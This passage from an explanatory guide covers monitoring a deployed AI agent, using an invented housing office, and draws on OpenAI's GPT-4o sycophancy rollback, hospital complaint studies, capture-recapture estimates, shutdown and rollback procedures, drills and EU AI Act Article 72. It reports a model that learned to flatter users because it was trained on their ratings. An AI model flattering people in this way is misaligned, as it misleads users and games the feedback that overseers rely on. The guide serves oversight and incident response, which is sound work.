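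Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

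OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update because the test users had responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback clearly showed a problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce it and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

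| Channel | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings in the A/B test | A small group liked the new version | Whether its answers were good for them |
| Expert testers | Something about the behaviour was wrong | What it was and how much it mattered |
| Users' complaints after the launch | The model was flattering people in ordinary use | How often this happened and how many people it harmed |

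The ratings fail the test of independence because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the model, then used the same kind of data to measure success in its A/B tests. If people tend to reward flattery, training would make the model more flattering and the A/B tests would count this as an improvement. The testers had a different definition of failure because they judged the model by OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

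In the blog note *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be overruling its testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. This seems right in hindsight, but it is harder to say what OpenAI should have concluded at the time. The company does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and if they objected to every second update, their unease was weak evidence.

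Instead of choosing between the testers and the metrics, OpenAI could have delayed the release, asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them and looked for a pattern. It could also have given the old and new versions the same fifty prompts in which a user announces a bad plan. This might have shown which version praised the plan more often.

OpenAI has since promised to block a launch when qualitative evidence points to behavioural problems, even if A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations and sometimes offer volunteers a trial version before launch. This account is the company's own and gives no figures for the number of testers, the size of the A/B test or the volume of complaints.

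### Investigating a contradiction

When two channels contradict each other, the organisation should find out why before it combines their results. Suppose the invented office scores each channel out of 100 and reports the average:

| | Metrics | Operator interventions | Incident reports | Feedback from affected people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 88 | 86 | 86 | 80 | 85 |
| April | 96 | 94 | 90 | 60 | 85 |

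The average has not changed, so a manager who sees only that number will miss that tenants have become much less satisfied while the other results seem to have improved. Changing the weights would not solve this, because some fall in one channel could always cancel a rise in another. The office should report the four results separately and have someone explain the gap.

An inquiry into a contradiction can be short:

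1. Name a person to carry it out and a date for the answer.
2. Check that both channels cover the same cases and period, and that they define failure in the same way.
3. Pick individual cases on which they differ, and read the action records.
4. Write down the explanation, or "unknown", and keep both original figures.

Suppose the office's metrics show that contractors reached 95% of leaks within three days, while a tenants' association says people are waiting two weeks. The office asks the association for 30 cases. In 18, the contractor arrived on time, found nobody at home and closed the job. In seven, the contractor came without the right part. In the other five, the tenant had the dates wrong. Most of the tenants were right about the wait, and the arrival times were also correct. The office had measured when the contractor arrived instead of when the leak stopped.

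Disagreements between channels about the same event can be useful. In *Getting the whole story*, Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) matched five years of patient complaints at a large London hospital with staff incident reports. Patients described more serious harm than staff did in 60% of the 446 events that appeared in both. In 78 cases the complaint described death or lasting harm, but staff had recorded 69% of these as near misses or as causing little or no harm. Averaging "death" and "no harm" would give "moderate harm", which neither side reported.

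In about a quarter of the 446 events, the patient and staff accounts complemented each other. For example, one patient complained of receiving a diagnosis two months after a scan, and staff found that the delay happened because nobody had alerted the specialist. In another 46%, patients and staff disagreed about why the problem had occurred. Van Dael and colleagues do not try to establish who was right.

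Staff reports that matched a complaint were also 5.8 times as likely as other staff reports to have been classed by the hospital as serious incidents. An office with little time could therefore start with the cases that appear in both channels.

### When the complaints are wrong

One objection to this approach is that a group that complains a lot can be wrong. If every burst of complaints changed the system, whoever complained most would control it.

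An inquiry does not have to lead to a change. Suppose a local newspaper criticises the housing office's agent, and within a week 50 tenants complain that the agent ignored them. The office reviews a random 25 of the complaints, taking five minutes on each, or about two hours in total. It finds that 22 concern repairs from before it introduced the agent. The office can explain publicly why it will not withdraw the agent, but it still has to deal with the other three complaints and check the 25 it did not review for urgent danger.

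The number of complaints should not decide how thoroughly the office investigates. One credible report of water near wiring deserves more effort than 50 complaints about the wording of a text message.

Automated alarms can also be wrong. In Microsoft's generative AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported. In its other cloud services, monitors had the lower rate, at 3.8% compared with 4.8% for people. The people reporting incidents were engineers and customers, so the figures are weak evidence about complaints on social media. They suggest that an organisation should check how often each channel has been right before assuming that software is more reliable than people.

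### Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded

The overlap between two channels can also help estimate how many incidents both missed. The method, capture-recapture, is commonly used to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish.

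Suppose that in one month the invented office receives 40 complaints from tenants and 30 reports from staff and contractors, all about repair requests that ended in harm. Six requests appear on both lists, so complaints cover 6 of the 30 cases that staff and contractors reported, or 20%. If complaints also cover 20% of all cases, the total is 40 / 0.2, or 200.

This simple calculation tends to give too high a number when the overlap is small. Chapman's formula corrects for that:

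estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of cases on both. The office's estimate is 41 × 31 / 7 − 1, or about 181 incidents. It knows of 40 + 30 − 6 = 64, so roughly 117 would be missing from both lists.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only six shared cases. Its approximate variance is:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)² × (m + 2))

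For the office, this gives a standard error of about 51 and a rough 95% range of 80 to 280. With nine shared cases instead of six, the estimate would be about 126.

### What can make the estimate wrong

Tyers lists the assumptions behind this type of estimate in the documentation for a statistical software package. The most important ones for the housing office are that it matches cases correctly between the two lists, that both lists cover the same closed set of incidents, and that appearing on one list does not affect a case's chance of appearing on the other.

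Correct matching is difficult. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, call missed matches a major problem. If the office overlooked two of the six shared cases because of a mistyped address, the estimate would rise from 181 to 253. False matches lower the estimate. At the London hospital, the researchers first linked 909 complaints to staff reports by patient. They later rejected 107 because the reports concerned a different patient, often with the same name, and 363 because no staff report described the same incident. The office should therefore match by case number and have someone read both accounts.

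For a period that has ended, the office should count harms by the date they happened instead of the date they were reported. A family that lost its heating in January may not complain until March, so the office would have to wait a few months before calculating January's total.

Both lists must also cover the same kind of event. If the London hospital entered its 5,265 complaints, 81,077 staff reports and few hundred matches, the formula would give a total of about a million incidents. Most of that total would be meaningless, because many complaints concern things staff would never file as safety incidents.

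The lists are often not independent. A plumber might encourage a tenant to complain, which increases the overlap, or a clerk might not file a report because the tenant has already complained, which reduces it. HRDAG (2015), a human rights group that uses such methods to estimate undocumented killings, explains that a two-list estimate is too low when dependence increases the overlap and too high when dependence reduces it.

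In the London study, patients' concerns had prompted 27.6% of the matched staff reports. If two of the housing office's six shared cases had reached the staff list only because the tenant complained, the office should remove those two from the staff list. That would leave 40 complaints, 28 staff and contractor reports and four shared cases, and raise the estimate from 181 to about 237.

The estimate is also too low when both channels tend to miss the same people, even if nobody influences anybody else. In the earlier example, the 120 harmed tenants with permanent leases made 36 complaints, while the 60 with temporary leases made only four. Suppose staff and contractors also report a larger share of the harm to permanent tenants, with 24 reports for them and six for temporary tenants. The two lists would then share 7.6 cases on average, compared with 6.7 if every harmed tenant had the same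 chance of appearing on each list. The simple calculation would give 158 incidents instead of the actual 180.

The office could make a separate estimate for each type of lease, but four complaints are too few for a useful one. The method also leaves out any tenants who have no chance of appearing on either list, such as those who pay a private plumber and tell nobody.

Complaints, claims and staff reports can together miss most of the harm found in patient records. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) started with 498 cases of harm that reviewers had found in the records of 14 Dutch hospitals. Only 18 of them appeared in any complaint, claim or staff report. Patients and relatives had reported nine and staff had reported ten, including one case that both groups reported.

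Chapman's formula would give an estimate of 54 from these figures, but the true total was at least 498. Chance could explain the error, because two independent lists this short, drawn from 498 cases, would share at least one case about 17% of the time. The housing office should therefore treat its 181 as a sign that it probably doesn't know about most of the harm, and get a more reliable figure from its calls to a random sample of tenants.

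## Responding to findings and testing the monitoring itself

At NIST's workshops in 2025, one participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who can act on a finding and who has to put things right, and Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. An organisation can settle these questions for its own system by deciding in advance how it can respond, who may order each response, and what it will do for people who have already been harmed.

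### Graded responses

The invented housing office could choose from five responses:

| Response | Who may order it | How fast it works | Service lost | Owed to people already affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check more cases | Analyst | Same day | None for tenants, but clerks lose time | A call to anyone the check finds in danger |
| Send one class of requests to clerks | Head of the clerks' team | Within an hour | Slower answers for that class | A new ranking for every open request in the class |
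| Narrow the agent's permissions, so that it ranks but cannot book | Repairs manager or finance officer | Within an hour | Clerks make the bookings by hand | Corrected bookings and refunds of any costs |
| Return to an earlier version | Repairs manager, with the provider | Up to a day or more | Recent improvements; old faults come back | A fresh look at everything the faulty version handled |
| Stop the agent | Any clerk on duty | Minutes | All automatic ranking and booking | All of the above, and a notice to everyone with an open request |

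Sending a class of requests to clerks for review works only if the class is small. Suppose 2,000 of the invented office's unreviewed requests each month are about leaks. Reviewing them all would add 100 a day to the 150 that the five clerks already receive. If 100 of the 2,000 mention a lamp, a socket or wiring, reviewing only those would add five a day. The search for those words has to cover the tenants' own messages, because the agent's summaries may omit them.

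Shutting the system down completely can also hurt people. The clerks would face 1,000 requests per working day, about 20 of them from homes without heating. If they spent one minute checking each request for danger only, each clerk would need three hours and 20 minutes. They could then deal with the emergencies first and leave minor repairs, such as dripping taps, for later. The office should write this routine down and practise it before a shutdown is needed.

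Any clerk should be able to stop the agent without asking, but only the repairs manager should restart it. A mistaken stop delays some repairs, but someone could die if clerks had to wait for a manager who was away on a Saturday. Staff should also be able to prevent new bookings without the provider's help, by withdrawing the agent's access to the booking tool.

Returning to an earlier version can take longer than people expect. OpenAI needed about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o. The housing office could send risky requests to clerks while it waits for the provider. It should also ask the provider now and then whether the earlier version still exists.

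None of these responses requires knowing the cause. In Microsoft's severe generative AI incidents, code bugs were the cause in 21.5% of cases, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Chen and colleagues explain that engineers under time pressure prefer quick measures such as returning to an earlier version. Even so, generative AI incidents took 1.12 time units to bring under control on average, compared with 0.65 in other cloud services. (The company doesn't disclose the unit.)

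A quick fix can leave the cause in place, as Anthropic's December 2024 workaround did. The office should therefore keep a case open until it has found the cause or recorded it as unknown, even if the immediate danger has passed.

Responses also change the data that the office monitors. Once clerks review every leak near wiring, for example, the number of overrides will probably rise even if the agent stays the same. Each response therefore belongs in the change register, with a date for reviewing whether the office still needs it.

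### Finding people the fault has already harmed

Correcting the agent helps only future tenants. To find the others, the office has to turn the cause into a search.

Suppose the invented office discovers on 21 January that the agent has been using the old summer rules, as in case 4417. An analyst searches the action records since 1 October, when the new rules should have taken effect, for heating requests that the agent ranked as routine after reading the old ones, and finds 90. The office could proceed like this:

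1. Call the 12 households that are still waiting, on the same day, and send an engineer.
2. Check the other 78 against the contractors' notes, which show that 60 homes were without heating for more than 24 hours.
3. Contact all 60, explain what happened, offer to refund costs such as electric heaters, and ask about harm that the records don't show.
4. Read a random sample of heating requests outside the 90, in case the search was too narrow.

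If the office waited for people to claim, it would miss many of them. In the earlier example, fewer than 7% of the harms to tenants with temporary leases led to a recorded complaint. Tenancy law determines whether these families are also entitled to a rent reduction or compensation, and the office should tell them how to claim.

Deletion limits how far back such a search can go. The office keeps coded fields, such as the rules version, for longer than full messages, so the analyst can search by rules version back to October. Finding summaries that left out a lamp requires the full messages, which the office deletes after three months. For the earlier period, the office could write to everyone who reported a leak and ask whether the water was near anything electrical.

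Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in the European Commission's draft incident report could mean the day someone fixed the system, the day the harm stopped, or the day people received a remedy. For the heating fault, these might be 21 January, 23 January and the middle of March. The office should record all three and close the case only after the last.

### Testing each channel from end to end

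An office can't tell from a quiet complaints inbox whether tenants are satisfied or the web form is broken. An end-to-end drill puts a known signal in at one end of a channel and follows it until somebody acts or the drill runs out of time. Planted cases already test whether clerks notice errors. The other three channels need their own tests:

- For complaints, a tester sends a false complaint through the public web form or telephone line, using only the information a tenant would have.
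- For metrics, an engineer feeds simulated failures into a test copy of the data that triggers real alerts.
- For incident reports, a contractor who has agreed to take part reports a staged near miss from an invented job sheet.

In each case, the coordinator records whether the signal arrived, how long each step took and who acted on it. The drill has to include the people who receive the alerts, because software can correctly deliver an alert to someone who has left the organisation.

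A metric test can also show the delay built into an alarm. One Microsoft monitor that Chen and colleagues reproduce raises a severe incident if more than 4% of calls fail over 60 minutes. Suppose calls arrive evenly and none failed in the previous hour. If every call starts failing, the 60-minute failure rate passes 4% in less than three minutes. If 5% start failing, it takes 48 minutes, and a steady failure rate of 3% never triggers the alarm. The engineer should also cut off the data completely, since a dashboard that receives no data can look the same as one that receives no errors.

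The safeguards for planted cases apply here too. Staff should know that drills happen, but they must treat every complaint as real until the coordinator tells them otherwise. One drill per channel every three months would be rare enough that staff have no good reason to dismiss a frightening message as a test.

### A drill in the housing office

In this invented drill, the coordinator creates a test record of a leak that the agent ranked as routine. A tester then complains through the web form: "I reported water dripping next to my bathroom lamp six days ago, and the plumber isn't coming until Friday."

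| Time | What happened | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:10 | The tester sends the complaint | |
| 09:11 | The software sends a reference number | The same |
| 11:40 | A clerk reads it, files it under "contractor late" and forwards it | The clerk rings the tenant at once and alerts the incident coordinator |
| Wednesday, 10:20 | A colleague sees that the visit isn't late yet, confirms Friday and closes the complaint | Someone opens the action record and finds that the summary left out the lamp |
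| Friday, 17:00 | The coordinator ends the drill; nobody has opened the action record | The office has searched for similar leaks and made them safe |

The complaint arrived within a minute, a clerk read it after two and a half hours, and the tester had an answer in just over 25 hours. If the office has a two-day target for replies, it would count this as a success. But nobody linked the complaint to the agent's ranking or recognised the danger.

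The clerk's menu had no category for a wrong ranking, and the complaint form had no question about whether anyone was in danger. The office could add both, and display the agent's ranking and the tenant's original message beside each complaint. It should also reread real complaints filed under "contractor late". If there were 50 in the past three months, reading them at five minutes each would take about four hours.

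The next drill should use a different fault and different wording, because staff will remember the lamp. One failed drill proves that a complaint can get lost, but it takes many successful drills to show that this is rare. If ten comparable drills all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

### Measuring the monitoring

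Drills test the monitoring against known faults under controlled conditions. The office can also judge its monitoring by how it dealt with real faults, using four measures, each of which can be misleading.

The measured time from first harm to detection depends on how thoroughly the office searches for the first harm. If it had stopped at case 4417, it would have counted eight days, from 13 to 21 January. Its search of past cases might show that the first family went cold on 4 October, which would make the delay 109 days. Judging staff by this number would discourage the search. Averages can also hide the worst case. If the year's five faults took 2, 3, 5, 9 and 109 days to detect, the median is five days and the mean about 26, so the office should also report the longest delay. All of these figures exclude faults that nobody has found yet.

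The share of incidents that outsiders found first shows how often the organisation's own checks were too slow. But the share can also fall because the organisation no longer hears about some of the incidents outsiders find. Suppose tenants were the first to find 10 of the invented office's 40 incidents, or 25%. If the office closes its telephone line and never hears about six of those 10, the share falls to 4 of 34, or 12%.

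The share of alarms acted on can rise while monitoring gets worse. In the earlier example, software flagged 1,139 rankings a month, of which 306 were wrong. If clerks checked a random 60% of the flags, they would find about 184 errors. If the office then raised the threshold so that the software flagged only 300 rankings, half of them wrong, and the clerks checked every one, the share acted on would rise to 100%, but they would find only 150 errors. The office also has to define "acted on" as examining the case and recording a decision, since clicking "acknowledge" doesn't show that anyone looked.

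Failures that no channel caught are the hardest to count because the office has to search for them separately. Suppose the office calls randomly chosen tenants over a year and finds 70 people who were harmed, 50 of whom appear nowhere else in its records. The ordinary channels missed about 71% of the harm in this sample. As with the audits, the office has to weight the groups before applying that figure to everyone. The calls still miss harm that tenants don't notice or don't want to mention, and better interviewing would raise the figure.

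### Cost and alarm fatigue

Participants in NIST's workshops named cost as a reason organisations avoid monitoring. One said that monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must be willing to pay more. Rao and colleagues cite a "monitorability tax", where a developer might accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep an agent's behaviour open to inspection.

Suppose the invented office spends 38 hours a month checking flagged rankings, 15 on the random audit, 76 on calls to tenants, 50 on incident reports and complaints, and 7 on everything else. That totals 186 hours, which is more than one full-time job, or about 33 seconds per request. If a clerk needs three minutes per request, handling the 17,000 unreviewed ones by hand would take 850 hours. Monitoring would therefore use up about 22% of the time the agent saves, and the office should budget for this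 when deciding whether to buy the agent.

AI providers reduce the cost by monitoring in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more thorough classifiers that examine what the filters flag, and other software that periodically reviews the combined logs. People still have to check many of the alerts. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem how to balance sensitivity against alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because there are too many alerts.

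The housing office could decide how many flags to check based on the time its clerks have. At two minutes each, the 57 flags a day would take almost two hours. If the clerks have one hour between them, they can check 30. They might take the 25 that would be most dangerous if the agent were wrong and choose five at random from the rest to see roughly what they are missing. The office can also combine duplicates, so that one storm doesn't produce fifty alarms. Before it removes an alarm that seems useless, it should check whether that alarm was ever the only one to detect a real fault.

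### What a small deployer should do first

A landlord with one clerk and 500 requests a month can't do all of this. A participant at the NIST workshops warned that an organisation without enough AI experts may end up with blind spots and overconfidence. The following steps need little expertise:

1. Make sure the clerk can stop the agent and handle emergencies without it.
2. Give tenants and contractors one telephone number and one address for problems, and name a person who reads the messages every day.
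3. Keep action records with version numbers, and a dated list of changes.
4. Have someone rank 20 random requests a month without seeing the agent's answers.
5. Send one false complaint every three months and follow it to the end.

The order of these steps is a judgement. The first two lead because they can prevent injury even when nobody understands the fault. Twenty requests a month reveal only common errors, but if a year's 240 requests included no serious error, the landlord could put the serious error rate below about 1.25%, provided the agent hadn't changed much. Automated judges and drift alarms can wait until somebody has time to respond to them.

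### Article 72 and the monitoring plan

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act makes some of this a duty for providers of high-risk systems. They must set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks, and use it to collect performance data throughout the product's lifetime and check whether the product still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyze how the product interacts with other AI systems.

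The European Union's final text of the 2026 Omnibus requires the monitoring system to be based on a plan that forms part of the product's technical documentation. The 2024 version already required this, but it also required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of the plan's elements, by 2 February 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that the Commission proposed removing the obligation to adopt a harmonised plan. The final text keeps a template but places it in guidance, due by 2 September 2027. Because guidance is not binding in the way the earlier act would have been, a provider can presumably organise its plan differently as long as it meets the article's requirements.

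The new deadline falls three months before the first high-risk duties apply, so providers will probably have to draft their plans before they see the template. Except for systems intended for public authorities, which have a separate deadline, systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. A provider therefore needs a reliable change register to know whether an older system has come under the Act.

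As a deployer, the housing office would not have to write the plan, but it could ask the provider which of the office's data the plan relies on. Article 72 doesn't mention drills or remedies for past cases, and a provider could comply with it even if a complaint about a wet lamp still went to the wrong desk.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

One participant at the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust companies to monitor their own compliance. Outside review is one answer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for reviewing an AI system throughout its life. It includes a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each group involved, a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's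 tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts.

They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system. However, they don't try to show that better processes lead to better outcomes, and they say that larger and longer studies are still necessary. Like their method, a shorter checklist for monitoring alone should look at results as well as procedures:

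| What to check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Monitoring claims can fail | One claim with its limit and owner, and a specific fault that would breach it |
| Staff record changes | The last three months of the change register, compared with the provider's release notes |
| Records can explain an action | The full record of a case the reviewer picks, including what the clerk saw |
| Error rates are realistic | The latest blind audit, with its sample size, margin of error and results for small groups |
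| Operators notice errors | The catch rate on planted cases, and how many cases it is based on |
| Staff and contractors can report safely | The written promise of protection and three closed reports, with causes and replies |
| Affected people can reach the office | The notice they receive, and results of random calls for each group |
| Data stay within their purpose | The purpose register, and the reasons given for opening five files |
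| Channels can fail independently | The grid of failures and channels, with the data source behind each entry |
| Someone can stop the system | The log of the latest stop test, with the time it took and who ordered it |
| The office helps people already harmed | For one fault, the search it ran, the people it contacted and what they received |
| Findings reach someone who acts | The timeline of the latest drill in each channel, and any changes that followed |

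The reviewer should choose the cases instead of accepting examples from the office, and speak to a clerk, a contractor and a tenant without a manager present. The reviewer can easily test some answers directly. For example, if the documents name someone who can restart the agent at weekends, the reviewer can phone that person on a Sunday.
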